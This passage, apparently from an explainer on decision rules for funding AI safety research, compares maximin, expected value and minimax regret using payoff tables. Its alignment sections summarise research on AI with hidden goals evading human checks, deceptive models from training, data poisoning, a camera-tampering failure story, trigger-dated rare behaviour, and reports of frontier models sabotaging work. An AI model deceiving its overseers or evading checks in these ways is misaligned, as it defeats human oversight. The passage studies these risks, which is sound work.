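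None of these replies shows that regulators should always follow maximin, and Sunstein does not think they should. He imagines a new technology that, compared with a ban, would bring net benefits of $2 billion a year at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst. Nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes. Maximin requires a ban, because a ban loses nothing. If a $10 million loss is tolerable, Sunstein would consider allowing the technology, and he suggests that in such cases regulators might choose by the best outcome instead.

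He proposes that anyone tempted by maximin should ask how bad the worst case is compared with other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by avoiding it. Both questions concern the size of payoffs, so people can sometimes answer them without probabilities. But they need to know roughly how much worse one outcome is than another, not just which is worse.

The running table has such a scale. A's worst payoff is 40 and C's is 30, but A scores 20 points lower than C under visible failures and 15 points lower under gradual loss of human influence. Sunstein gives no formula for weighing these differences. A funder could reasonably decide that 10 points of extra protection under one threat model are not worth losing more under each of the other two. Most people would decide differently if A's worst payoff were 90 and C's were still 30.

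The table leaves out the gains that regulators would forgo by not allowing AI development. Sunstein says that eliminating AI's worst-case scenarios would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. If he is right, the decision does not meet the condition that people care little about what they give up, since a patient whose disease AI might help cure has an obvious reason to care.

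Rawls's second condition is about how much people value gains above a secure minimum, so a defender of precaution can't show that AI meets it by comparing these gains with human extinction, however small they may be beside it. The defender has a better argument if the precaution only delays the gains. Society loses less by waiting five years for a cure than by never having it, though the delay would be fatal for some patients. Whether AI meets the condition therefore depends on the particular restriction, and a permanent ban is the hardest to defend.

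Precautions can also have bad worst cases. A ban on AI might deprive people of a tool that would have stopped a pandemic, so a funder applying maximin has to consider the worst case of banning AI as well as the worst case of building it. Sunstein adds that someone facing many possible catastrophes could spend everything on the first few and have nothing left for less extreme hazards, even those with a 90 percent chance of occurring.

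Sunstein still favours strong protective measures when the probability of catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He includes AI as a possible case and accepts that this approach may lead people to take too many precautions. He presents his position as a judgement that cannot be derived from decision theory.

### Adding a nearly hopeless threat model

Another problem with maximin is that it can make the choice depend on a scenario in which almost nothing helps. Suppose the funder adds a threat model in which an AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful within days, without warning. All four bets do very badly in this scenario, but B does slightly better than the rest.

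| Bet | Hidden misalignment | Visible failures | Gradual loss of human influence | Nearly hopeless | Worst payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 | 45 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 20 | 95 | 50 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 30 | 80 | 60 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 20 | 65 | 80 | 5 | 5 |

Maximin now picks B instead of A, although B had tied for last in the three-column table. B wins by one percentage point. A's 20-point advantage over B under hidden misalignment now doesn't affect the choice, because that column is no longer the worst.

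Nobody could estimate the new payoffs precisely enough to support this result. If B scored 5 like the others, all four would tie, and a funder who broke the tie by comparing the second-worst payoffs would return to A. An error of one point in the least understood column can therefore change where the whole grant goes. The problem gets worse as people imagine more scenarios, since anyone can describe one that defeats nearly every programme.

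Expected value is much less sensitive to adding the nearly hopeless threat model. Suppose a funder already favours A, with credences of 0.8 in hidden misalignment and 0.1 in each of the other two original threat models. If the funder adds the new threat model and shrinks the other credences in proportion, A keeps the highest expected value until the credence in the new threat model passes about 0.92.

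Gardiner replies that far-fetched scenarios should be kept out of the table, because his principle applies only to realistic threats. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, reports that scholars of the precautionary principle agree on requiring some minimum plausibility, which one of them calls an "anti-paranoia requirement". If the nearly hopeless threat model doesn't meet that minimum, the funder can delete its column and choose A.

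Such a threshold is hard to apply without using probabilities. Dismissing a scenario as unrealistic means judging it very unlikely, and the case for maximin began from the claim that the funder can't make judgements of that kind. Sunstein notices the puzzle and suggests that Gardiner must mean that people sometimes know a probability is trivial even when they can't estimate others. This position is coherent, because a funder may have no idea whether hidden misalignment is likelier than visible failures and still be confident that a wizard will not destroy the world.

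Even so, the threshold can have an abrupt effect. If the funder excludes anything with a probability below 1 percent, they back A when the nearly hopeless threat model has a probability of 0.9 percent, but B when it has a probability of 1.1 percent. Any probability from 1.1 to 100 percent leads to the same choice. Critics have made this complaint about the precautionary principle in general. Hopster replies that the threshold reasonably separates evidence that justifies precautions from evidence that does not, and that there are clear examples on either side of a vague boundary. His example of a threat without enough evidence is the fear that 5G telephone networks will damage people's health.

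His reply works for wizards and 5G. It is less convincing for AI, where some of the most pessimistic experts think a nearly hopeless situation is the most likely one, while others consider it science fiction. Hopster also describes the difficulty of combining a probability with doubts about its source, a problem he thinks he can solve. A climate model might give an 18 percent chance that an ice sheet will start to collapse by 2050, but the model might be inadequate. A funder who reads a forecast of sudden AI takeover faces the same difficulty and must decide whether a shaky estimate of 5 percent passes the threshold.

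### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

A funder can be cautious without looking only at the worst case. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons to attend to bad scenarios. One is that we lack precise probabilities and should decide as if the true ones were unfavourable. The other is risk-avoidance, which can apply even when we know the probabilities.

Buchak develops the second. Her rule starts with an option's worst payoff and adds each step up to a better one, multiplied by a weight smaller than the probability of doing at least that well. In one version, the weight is the square of that probability. With the original credences of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, C starts at 30. It has a 0.8 chance of reaching at least 60 and a 0.5 chance of reaching 80, so its score is 30 + 0.8² × 30 + 0.5² × 20 = 54.2. B scores 50.45, D 50.15 and A 46.95.

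C overtakes B because its payoffs are less spread out, while A stays last. A would come first only if the funder were far more cautious, for example by using fifth powers instead of squares. If the funder adds the nearly hopeless threat model with a credence of 1 percent, each score falls by about a point and the order stays the same.

This calculation applies the extra caution only to the uncertainty between columns. If the funder applied it to the final outcomes, catastrophe or no catastrophe, the rule would favour the bet with the highest overall chance of avoiding catastrophe, which is again B.

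Buchak argues that when we choose for people whose attitudes to risk we don't know, we should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. This is relevant to AI policy as well as climate policy, because much of the danger falls on people who have no say in the decision. But a funder who turned to maximin to avoid relying on credences would still need them to apply Buchak's rule.

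## Worst-case assumptions in alignment research

Many alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what their developers intend, assume that anything that could go wrong will, which sounds like maximin. Shlegeris (2021), in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, lists six reasons for this assumption and warns that people often confuse them. Four are mainly beliefs about the world, and one is an expected value argument. Only the remaining reason, the wish for a solution that works in every case, involves a true worst-case rule, and researchers apply that rule to technical methods, not to the choice of what to fund.

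If a critic calls a scenario far-fetched, someone who believes it will happen has to defend that belief with evidence, but someone making an expected value argument can agree that it is unlikely and still work on it.

### Believing that things will go badly

The clearest reason to expect the worst is the presence of an adversary. Suppose an AI has hidden goals, and ten clever people check its proposed actions for traps. Shlegeris expects the AI to find a harmful action that all ten miss. Only a tiny fraction of possible actions would be disastrous, but that is little reassurance because the AI is searching for exactly those.

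This belief about what an AI would do affects the payoffs in the running table. A funder who thinks an AI would evade any imperfect detector should give A a payoff well below 40 under hidden misalignment. If that payoff were below 30, maximin would pick C instead of A, so more pessimism about the AI can lead a maximin funder away from research on hidden goals.

Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes case studies from 2026 in which frontier models from several developers misbehaved, including by sabotaging work. These cases make it more credible that an AI would act against its overseers, but they don't show that it would find every gap in their defences.

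Things can also go badly without an adversary if most of the possible outcomes are bad. Shlegeris cites an argument by Evan Hubinger and colleagues that training can produce a deceptive AI in more ways than it can produce a reliably aligned one. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network during training, does not specifically search for deceptive models, so if half the models it might find were aligned, developers would have about an even chance of getting an aligned one.

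Shlegeris admits he had been mixing up these two reasons himself. If developers close nine of the ten loopholes through which a misaligned AI could pass their tests, they gain little, because the AI can use the tenth. But if they change the training so that misaligned models appear a tenth as often, they remove about nine-tenths of the danger from a single training run. One commenter on the post added that developers may keep training models until a dangerous one appears. If one run in a thousand produces such a model, a thousand independent runs have about a 63 percent chance of producing at least one.

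Many unlikely failures can also add up to a large risk. Shlegeris thinks it is not very likely that a terrorist will join the team labelling an AI's training data and poison the data, but guesses that there are a hundred scenarios about as plausible. Another commenter had worked at a mortgage company whose software relied on a dozen outside services. If each service works 95 percent of the time and they fail independently, all twelve work only 54 percent of the time.

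Believing that small risks accumulate doesn't settle which of them to fix. That is an expected value decision, since it depends on how much risk each fix removes and the resources it takes. Maximin would be a poor guide here. If the payoff table had a column for each of a hundred equally bad failure modes, fixing ninety-nine would leave the worst payoff unchanged.

Shlegeris credits Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, with the remaining belief, that people's plans are usually too optimistic. A funder who agrees should lower the payoffs before applying any rule. Cutting every payoff in the table by a quarter would not change the ranking under expected value or maximin, so the correction affects the choice only if planners overestimate some bets more than others.

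### Working where effort matters most

Mary Phuong, who discussed the post with Shlegeris, proposed separating two questions: when to believe that things will go badly, and when to focus on worlds in which they do. An expected value argument can answer the second without any general pessimism. Suppose the chance of success, p, is a logistic function of alignment progress, a, minus the difficulty of the problem, d:

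p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − d)))

This curve is S-shaped, nearly flat at both ends and steepest in the middle. Its slope is the gain from a little more progress:

dp/da = p(1 − p)

| Chance of success now | p(1 − p) | Chance after 0.1 units more progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | 1.1% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 10.9% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 52.5% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 90.9% |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 99.1% |

A little extra progress is worth about 25 times as much when the chance of success is 50 percent as when it is 1 or 99 percent. When alignment is almost hopeless, the extra progress probably won't be enough, and when it is easy, people will probably succeed anyway.

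A researcher also has to consider how likely each kind of world is. Suppose an optimist has a credence of 0.7 in an easy world where the chance of success is 99 percent, 0.25 in a middling world where it is 50 percent, and 0.05 in a nearly hopeless world where it is 1 percent. The optimist's overall probability of catastrophe is about 18 percent. A pessimist who swaps the first and last credences gets about 82 percent.

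Each can choose one of three projects, one for each world. All three add the same small amount of progress, but only in their own world. For the optimist, the project for the middling world scores 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, compared with 0.7 × 0.0099 = 0.0069 for the easy world. The pessimist's figures are the same with the easy and nearly hopeless worlds swapped, so both choose the project for the middling world, which is worse than the optimist expects and better than the pessimist expects. A maximin chooser would pick the project for the nearly hopeless world, because it raises the lowest chance of success slightly above 1 percent.

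Shlegeris thinks this largely explains why many prominent alignment researchers who put the probability of doom well below 50 percent focus on surprisingly bad scenarios. People who put it above 50 percent should focus on scenarios that are better than they expect. He finds the same reasoning in a dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. One character thinks a careless project is so unlikely to build a secure system that small improvements to it are not worth her time.

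The argument does not always favour the 50 percent world. A commenter noted that if everyone else is already working there, a newcomer may do more good elsewhere. If crowding cuts the progress a newcomer adds in that world to a tenth, the gain falls from 0.25 to 0.025, less than the 0.09 available where the chance of success is 10 or 90 percent. It also matters that some ideas and skills are useful in every world, and that some failures are worse than others. The logistic curve is an assumption too, and if the true curve were steepest at 20 percent, researchers should look for harder problems.

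### Solving the hardest case

Cryptographers often assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, because a method that keeps messages private under that assumption will also work against weaker eavesdroppers. They do not believe that this usually happens. Similarly, some alignment researchers design training methods that assume they will have no tools for understanding an AI's internal workings, even though they expect to have some.

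*My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021) describes a research programme built on worst-case assumptions. Christiano wants to avoid what he calls "egregious misalignment", in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists correction. He starts with a proposed training method and tries to think of a plausible story in which it produces such an AI, or makes AI too costly to compete. If he finds one, he rejects or revises the method. Otherwise, he specifies it in more detail, which makes failures easier to spot. A method that passes these checks is ready to build and test.

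In one example, a model predicts what cameras will show after different actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI chooses actions whose videos they rate highly. In Christiano's failure story, the AI finds a plan to take control of the cameras and show people pleasant but false footage. He thinks this kind of failure is fairly likely eventually but far from certain, and for his purposes it only has to be plausible.

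When every method seems to fail, Christiano examines the stories of how they fail more closely. He dropped one in which an AI simulated the world atom by atom, because a computer could not simulate a world that includes the computer itself in that detail, but the basic problem came back in a more realistic form. He may also add an explicit assumption about the world and discard any story that violates it. If he can find neither a method nor a suitable assumption, he tries to combine the stories into an argument for why alignment might be impossible.

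Christiano uses a worst-case rule, rejecting a method if it has one plausible failure, no matter how well it works otherwise. Unlike maximin, which always selects an option, his rule can reject every method he has.

He adopted the rule for different reasons. He guessed that there was a 25 to 50 percent chance of finding a method for which nobody could describe a plausible way it would fail, and he considered that chance high enough to gamble on. He also expected the rule to speed up his work, because it is often easier to think of one way a method could fail than to predict how it will behave in practice.

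Whether such a method exists is a fact about the world, like which threat model is true. If Christiano had used maximin to choose his research, he would have had to judge his programme by the case where no such method exists, in which it could at best help explain why. He also thought there was perhaps a 50 percent chance that theory would yield no big insights and only empirical work would matter. Maximin would probably have favoured the empirical work. Christiano recommended doing both in parallel, and chose theory himself because he thought its chances were good enough.

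### Eliciting latent knowledge, and what followed

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), applies this approach to the camera problem. If an AI's predictions take account of tampering with the cameras, then in some sense the AI knows about the tampering. The problem is how to train it to tell people. *ARC's first technical report*, which announced the work, identifies the core difficulty as learning how to translate between the AI's model of the world and a human's.

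In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for solutions to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which it called unsolved in the worst case. For every training strategy it had considered, ARC could describe a model that would give clearly bad answers to straightforward questions despite having the information to answer them correctly. It added that such situations might or might not arise in practice. On its website, ARC acknowledges that the main drawback of the worst-case approach is that it may miss strategies that would work because of how realistic AI models are built.

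The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later moved towards explaining how neural networks produce their behaviour. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes an attempt to combine the study of networks' internal workings with formal verification, which uses mathematics to check that a system behaves as required. ARC hoped to verify that a network would not behave dangerously in unforeseen situations.

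In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) presented ARC's work on failures too rare to find by random testing. His example is a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. His team tested ways of estimating the probability of rare events in small language models with one to four layers. These methods must produce a number, unlike a search for any plausible failure. But even an accurate probability may not hold after deployment, because an event that is rare in testing can become common when conditions change.

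By 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was working on more concrete mathematical problems. Many were inspired by what *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* calls the Matching Sampling Principle. One aim is to estimate a network's behaviour from its internal structure at least as well as by running it on many sample inputs. ARC also launched a public contest to improve its estimates for simple networks with random weights. Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, has said that ARC cannot yet fully explain even the simplest networks.

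He now defends the work as a backup in case existing alignment methods fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He thinks there is a 20 to 30 percent chance that they will. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. Including smaller benefits, he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, for example, 20 percent to 19.6 percent. This is an expected value argument, and a funder can compare the estimated reduction with what the same money would achieve elsewhere.

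### When the worst case is too hard

One commenter on Shlegeris's post, who had written a doctoral thesis on worst-case assumptions, thought that most such assumptions make the alignment problem impossible to solve. The commenter expected methods based on realistic, tested assumptions to keep working as AI advanced, perhaps up to human-level systems. The commenter also doubted that anyone could make a language model fully resistant to hostile inputs with the techniques then available, but thought researchers would learn something useful by trying.

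Machine learning has a general version of this problem. If the data could follow any pattern, no learning method can guarantee better predictions than guessing. Finding the method with the best worst case may then be easy, because all methods have equally bad worst cases. Another commenter observed that people want an acceptable result, which the best worst case usually isn't.

Christiano can answer that his rule covers only plausible failures, and that he is willing to add assumptions when the problem looks impossible. A reader of his essay complained that the alignment community is far too reluctant to add them. The dispute is then over which assumptions are safe. Christiano admits that "plausible" is vague, but thinks researchers can sharpen it by working through failure stories in detail.

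Another reply to Shlegeris suggested aiming for low *regret*, meaning a small shortfall from the best available alternative, which may be achievable in the worst case even though good predictions may not be. Suppose you have to predict each day whether it will rain, after hearing from N forecasters. If the weather can follow any pattern, you can't guarantee few mistakes. But by giving more weight to forecasters who have done well, and choosing one at random according to those weights, you can keep your expected number of mistakes over T days within √((T/2) ln N) of the best forecaster's total. With 10 forecasters and 1,000 days, that is at most about 34 extra expected mistakes, however the weather turns out.

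The commenter hoped that stopping a robot from deliberately killing people would be a similarly sensible goal in the worst case, but did not claim to know it was feasible. The guarantee for weather forecasts does not show that it is, because that guarantee depends on learning from mistakes, and there would be no chance to learn after an irreversible catastrophe.

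## Minimax regret: choosing by the largest missed gain

The *regret* of a bet under a threat model is the best payoff available under that threat model minus the payoff of the bet itself. *Minimax regret* is the rule of choosing the bet whose largest regret is smallest. In the notation used for expected value, the regret of bet b under threat model t is:

R(b, t) = max u(b′, t) − u(b, t), where b′ ranges over every available bet

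Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951, three years before he published his theorem about expected value. He was reviewing Wald's book, and Dominitz and Manski describe the proposal as an answer to Wald's pessimism. Material from cemmap, a London econometrics research centre, quotes Savage as calling Wald's rule "ultra-pessimistic". He complained that it could lead people to act as if they knew nothing, no matter how much relevant evidence they could collect.

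To build the regret table, the funder finds the best payoff in each column of the original table. These are 40 under hidden misalignment (from A), 95 under visible failures (from B) and 80 under gradual loss of human influence (from D). The funder then subtracts each bet's payoff from the best one in its column. C's regrets are 40 − 30 = 10, 95 − 80 = 15 and 80 − 60 = 20.

| Bet | Hidden misalignment | Visible failures | Gradual loss of human influence | Largest regret |
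|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: detecting hidden goals | 0 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| B: finding and fixing visible failures | 20 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| C: security and incident response | 10 | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| D: institutions that keep people in charge | 20 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

C has the smallest maximum regret. Its result is within 20 points of the best bet's under every threat model, though C is never the best bet itself. The three rules lead to different choices from the same table: B by expected value with the original credences, A by maximin and C by minimax regret.

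### Why it differs from maximin

A threat model under which nothing helps much creates little regret. The nearly hopeless threat model, with payoffs of 5, 6, 5 and 5, switched the maximin choice from A to B. But its regrets are only 1, 0, 1 and 1, so every bet's largest regret stays the same and C is still the minimax regret choice. Anderson and Zachary give this as a main attraction of the rule for planning power stations and other infrastructure (*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, 2022).

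Regret cancels any cost that every option shares. Suppose a British planner is deciding how much generating capacity to build without knowing whether homes will switch to hydrogen heating. If they do, the hydrogen network will be expensive however many power stations the planner builds. That cost could determine which scenario looks worst, and so affect a choice based on worst-case costs, but it doesn't change the regrets.

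A funder using minimax regret needs to know how much better one bet is than another under each threat model, but not how dangerous that threat model is overall. If people turn out to be worse at holding on to their influence than the table assumes, for example, every payoff in the last column might fall by 30 points. A's worst payoff would then be 15 and maximin would select C instead, but the regrets would not change. Once the funder has credences, they can also choose by expected value using only the differences between bets under each threat model.

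Savage's complaint about evidence also applies to the running table. If a study revealed the true threat model before the funder had to choose, the funder would back A, B or D as appropriate and get 40, 95 or 80. The worst of these is 40, which A already guarantees, so a maximin funder would not give up any points for the study. Under minimax regret, the study would reduce the largest regret from 20 to 0, so it would be worth giving up anything less than 20 points for it.

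Anderson and Zachary compared the two rules on problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing every cost at random between 0 and 1. Minimising the worst cost gave an average cost of 0.343, and minimising the largest regret gave 0.329. Picking the option with the lowest average cost would give 0.325. Minimax regret comes close to that figure without using probabilities, though a test that scores rules by average cost is bound to favour expected value.

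Minimax regret still ignores how likely each threat model is. Suppose someone describes a far-fetched one in which A scores 90 and every other bet scores 10. B, C and D would each have a regret of 80 in the new column, so the funder would have to choose A, even if its credence in this threat model were one in a million. A scenario in which every bet does badly has little effect under this rule, but a far-fetched one in which a single bet does far better than the rest can determine the choice. The funder therefore still needs some test of plausibility, which raises the same difficulties as it did for maximin.

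### Splitting the budget

If the funder can divide the money and each bet contributes in proportion to its share, the best split under minimax regret is about 27 percent to B, 40 percent to C and 33 percent to D. Its payoffs are 24, 79 and 64, each 16 points below the best available, so the largest regret falls from 20 to 16.

If C's share is c and the rest is divided between B and D, the regret under hidden misalignment is 20 − 10c, and the regrets under the other two threat models add up to 30 + 5c. If all three regrets equal R, then R = 20 − 10c and 2R = 30 + 5c, which gives c = 0.4 and R = 16.

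No split can bring the largest regret below 16. With credences of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 in the three threat models, the average regret is 16 for B, C and D, and 28 for A. Any mixture of them therefore has an average regret of at least 16, and its largest regret can't be below its average. B, C and D also have the same expected value, 62, with those credences. A funder who adopts the split acts as though they held these credences, much as a maximin funder acts as though hidden misalignment were certain.

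Minimax regret divides the money here, whereas maximin would put it all into A and expected value with the original credences would put it all into B. The split is not clearly better than funding C alone. It loses 6 points under hidden misalignment and 1 under visible failures but gains 4 under gradual loss of human influence, and only someone who cares specifically about the largest regret would be sure to want that trade. If a programme needs a minimum budget to achieve anything, 27 percent of the money might also buy much less than 27 percent of its benefit.

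Manski divides a population between two treatments by giving each a share proportional to its largest possible advantage over the other. Suppose an established treatment saves between 50 and 70 percent of patients, and a new one saves between 40 and 90 percent. The new treatment could be better by up to 40 percentage points and the established one by up to 30, so the new one goes to 40/70 of patients, or about 57 percent. The largest regret is then about 17 points, compared with 30 if everyone gets the new treatment and 40 if everyone gets the established one. Maximin would give everyone the established treatment, because its worst case is better.

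### Manski's case for the rule

Manski recommends minimax regret to planners who cannot defend a probability for each theory that fits the evidence. The rule appeals to him because the largest regret measures how far ignorance of the truth could make a decision fall short of the best one. The worst payoff does not measure this, since a bad result may have been unavoidable.

Manski also argues that minimax regret should replace the way medical researchers often use statistical tests. By convention, a trial allows a 5 percent chance of adopting a new treatment that is no better than the old one, and a 10 to 20 percent chance of rejecting one that is better. He sees no reason for a doctor to care less about the second error than the first. The convention also does not account for how much harm each error does.

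Regret corrects both faults. In a given state of the world, the expected regret of a procedure for choosing between two treatments is the probability that it selects the wrong one, multiplied by the harm from that mistake. If both kinds of mistake were equally harmful, error rates of 5 and 20 percent would mean accepting four times as much expected harm from one as from the other. A funder who refused to support work on hidden goals until the evidence for them was statistically significant would be accepting a similar imbalance.

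Public bodies have another reason to like minimax regret. Anderson and Zachary note that officials often need a clear procedure that protects them from accusations of favouritism, and planners who use the rule, under the name "Least Worst Regret", can avoid arguing about probabilities. But the choice of scenarios can be just as arbitrary as the choice of probabilities. When an option consists of n quantities that can vary continuously, at most n + 1 scenarios are enough to determine the answer. The funder's split has three free quantities, since the four shares must add up to 100 percent. If the funder listed a hundred threat models, at most four would determine the split, and deleting the others would not change it.

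Manski does not claim that minimax regret is the correct rule, only that it is a reasonable one.

### When an unchosen bet changes the choice

The main objection to minimax regret is that adding a bet can change which of the original bets the funder chooses. Suppose someone proposes bet E (unrelated to the dominated bet E in the first section), a drastic plan to keep AI out of government and business, with payoffs of 20, 20 and 100. This raises the best payoff under gradual loss of human influence from 80 to 100, so every original bet's regret in that column goes up by 20.

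| Bet | Hidden misalignment | Visible failures | Gradual loss of human influence | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 35 | 55 | 55 |
| B | 20 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| C | 10 | 15 | 40 | 40 |
| D | 20 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| E | 20 | 75 | 0 | 75 |

Adding E moves the whole grant from C to D, even though the payoffs of C and D have not changed. E has the largest regret of all, so the rule would not select E itself. Under expected value or maximin, adding E could not have changed how C and D compare.

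Even in the original table, C loses to B and D separately but beats both when all three are on the list. If the funder could choose only between B and C, the largest regrets would be 10 for B and 15 for C, so B would win. Between C and D, they would be 20 and 15, so D would win. Pairwise comparisons can also form a cycle. With payoffs of (10, 20, 40), (40, 10, 20) and (20, 40, 10), the second bet beats the first, the third beats the second and the first beats the third.

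Minimax regret violates the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which says that adding an option should not change the choice unless the new option is the one chosen. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) concludes from this that no single ranking of options can describe someone who minimises regret. A full description has to state what the person would choose from each possible list of options.

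The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954, and Manski (2008) replies to it in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge*. He imagines a farmer who wants to make as much profit as possible from the crops actually available. The farmer doesn't care whether the choice is consistent with what they would have planted if the seed merchant had stocked something else. Manski adds that Chernoff felt a reasonable rule should meet the condition, but never showed that breaking it leads to worse results.

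This is a good reply for someone who chooses once from a fixed list, which is the case Manski has in mind. It helps a grant committee less, because proposals keep arriving and the people who submit them want to influence the result. Anderson and Zachary warn that firms competing for a contract could exploit the rule. In the same way, a supporter of D who expected C to win could submit E to change the choice to D, with no hope of getting E funded.

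Such manipulation has a limit. Research into axioms for regret-based rules, which began with the mathematician John Milnor in 1951, has produced a weaker condition that minimax regret does meet. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) calls it the independence of never strictly optimal alternatives. If some existing bet is at least as good as a new bet under every threat model, adding the new bet can't change the choice unless the funder chooses the new bet.

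*Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that this rules out the *decoy effect*, in which shoppers become more likely to buy a product when the shop displays an inferior version beside it. E changes the choice only because it beats every other bet under gradual loss of human influence. The committee can protect itself by checking that claim, since C would remain the choice if E's true payoff there were 80 or less.

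A defender could also say that the switch makes sense because, once E is possible, a funder who ignores gradual loss of human influence misses a larger gain than before, and D misses the least of that gain among the original bets. But this only restates what regret measures. Someone who cares about the chance of catastrophe, and not about how it compares with the chance under a rejected plan, still has no reason to switch.

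The forum post *Must humans obey the Axiom of Irrelevant Alternatives?* suggests another defence, that a new option may carry information about the old ones. If a credible team believes it could reach 100, perhaps gradual loss of human influence is easier to prevent than the funder thought. The funder should then revise D's payoff, whichever rule they use. This defence does not apply to the example, because the payoffs of the original bets are fixed and E provides no information about them.

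### A climate policy chosen by minimax regret

Economists have applied minimax regret to climate and energy policy for years. Cai (2025) reviews this work in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* and considers maximin often too conservative and minimax regret less so. In one application, which is close to the funder's problem, the choice is how much to invest in agricultural research without knowing how the world's population and economy will develop.

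*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent example, uses regret to measure how robust a policy is. It uses integrated assessment models, which link the economy to the climate. It combines five projections of population, economic growth and emissions with two climate models, two assumptions about the cost of cutting emissions and five accounts of the economic damage from warming, for a total of 100 model structures.

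Within each structure, Rennels and colleagues gave probabilities where they could to uncertain quantities, such as how strongly the climate responds to emissions, and averaged over them, but they gave no probabilities to the structures themselves. The running table also separates uncertainty within a structure from uncertainty about which structure is right.

For each structure, they calculated the path of emissions cuts that gave the highest expected welfare. They then tested these 100 policies under all 100 structures, which produced 10,000 results. A policy's regret under a structure was how much less welfare it produced than the policy designed for that structure.

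The policy with the smallest maximum regret reaches net zero carbon dioxide emissions by 2050 and soon afterwards starts removing carbon dioxide from the air. About 80 percent of the candidate policies reach net zero after 2050, and 30 percent after 2100. Rennels and colleagues also calculated the policy that maximises average welfare when all 100 structures are equally likely. It reaches net zero nearly thirty years later than the minimax regret policy.

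Under the minimax regret policy, peak warming averages 2.2°C across the structures and ranges from 1.8 to 2.6°C. Across all candidate policies and structures, it averages 2.6°C and ranges from 1.8 to 5°C. The averages are fairly close, but the minimax regret policy avoids the hottest outcomes.

The choice is so strict because emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much causes roughly four times as much regret on average as emitting 500 billion tonnes too little, and about fifteen times as much in the worst case. The largest regrets arise under one of the five accounts of damage, in which warming permanently slows economic growth. The result therefore relies heavily on the account that needed the most adjustment. It implied absurd benefits for cold countries over the centuries, up to thousands of times their baseline economic output, so the researchers had to cap its effects.

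The thirty-year gap reflects more than the decision rule, and much of it may come from the list of candidates. As a check, Rennels and colleagues also selected the candidate with the lowest average regret, and it too reaches zero in 2050. With equal weights, that candidate also has the highest average welfare, because the best achievable welfare under each structure is the same whichever candidate is picked. Equal weights therefore favour a 2050 date when the choice is among the 100 candidates, and a date nearly thirty years later when any path is allowed.

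That list contains only policies that are best under some structure, so it may leave out good compromises. In the running table, the same procedure would list A, B and D but not C. B and D would then tie, each with a largest regret of 30. Rennels and colleagues acknowledge other limits, including that they did not vary how they modeled the cost of cutting emissions, and that their policies never change as people learn more.

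### What AI threat models would need

Climate researchers could assemble their 100 structures from published models. AI safety has few such models, and most accounts of catastrophe exist only in words. Someone would have to make each threat model precise enough to estimate how every bet would perform under it. Twenty threat models and ten bets would require 200 estimates, many of them on questions that experts seldom consider, such as how much research on detecting hidden goals would help if the real danger were gradual loss of human influence.

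The team must also decide which uncertainties to average over. In the maximin example, hidden misalignment came in two forms, and A scored 65 against one and 15 against the other. If the team averages those scores back to 40, C is the choice, but if it treats the two forms as separate threat models, C's largest regret rises to 35 and C ties with A. A defensible analysis would average only where evidence supports the probabilities, and would show how the answer changes when the team averages over different uncertainties.

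The list of threat models needs similar care, since a few extreme entries could determine the result. The team should agree on what evidence a threat model needs to be included, ideally before anyone knows which bet it would favour. The list of bets should include compromises like C as well as the best bet for each threat model. It should also include funding a bet for two years and then reconsidering, an option the climate study did not model.

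A team could start without precise figures for every cell, because some disagreements don't affect the choice. If the other payoffs stay the same, C has the lowest maximum regret whether A's payoff under hidden misalignment is 25, 40 or 55, and the funder would switch to A only if that payoff exceeded 65. The choice is more sensitive to D's payoff under gradual loss of human influence. Raising that payoff from 80 to just over 90 would move the grant from C to D.

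## Imprecise credences and the rules that go with them

Someone who can't defend a single credence may still be able to defend a range. Sunstein's regulators, for example, put the probability of a catastrophe between 1 and 5 percent. *Imprecise credences* represent such beliefs with a set of probability distributions instead of one. The set contains every distribution the person considers reasonable on the evidence, and each distribution gives every threat model an exact credence.

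Suppose the funder thinks the credence in hidden misalignment could reasonably be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, with the remainder split five to three between visible failures and gradual loss of human influence. The original credences of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 are in this set. The funder has reasons to reject 0.01 as too low and 0.9 as too high for hidden misalignment, but no reason to prefer 0.2 to 0.35.

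Imprecise credences differ from having no probabilities at all, because a funder with none could not reject even 0.01 or 0.9. They also differ from a single credence held with little confidence. Someone might start at 0.3 and expect to change their mind after reading the next good paper, but until then they would rank the bets using 0.3, whereas a funder with imprecise credences has no single number to use.

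### Ellsberg's urn

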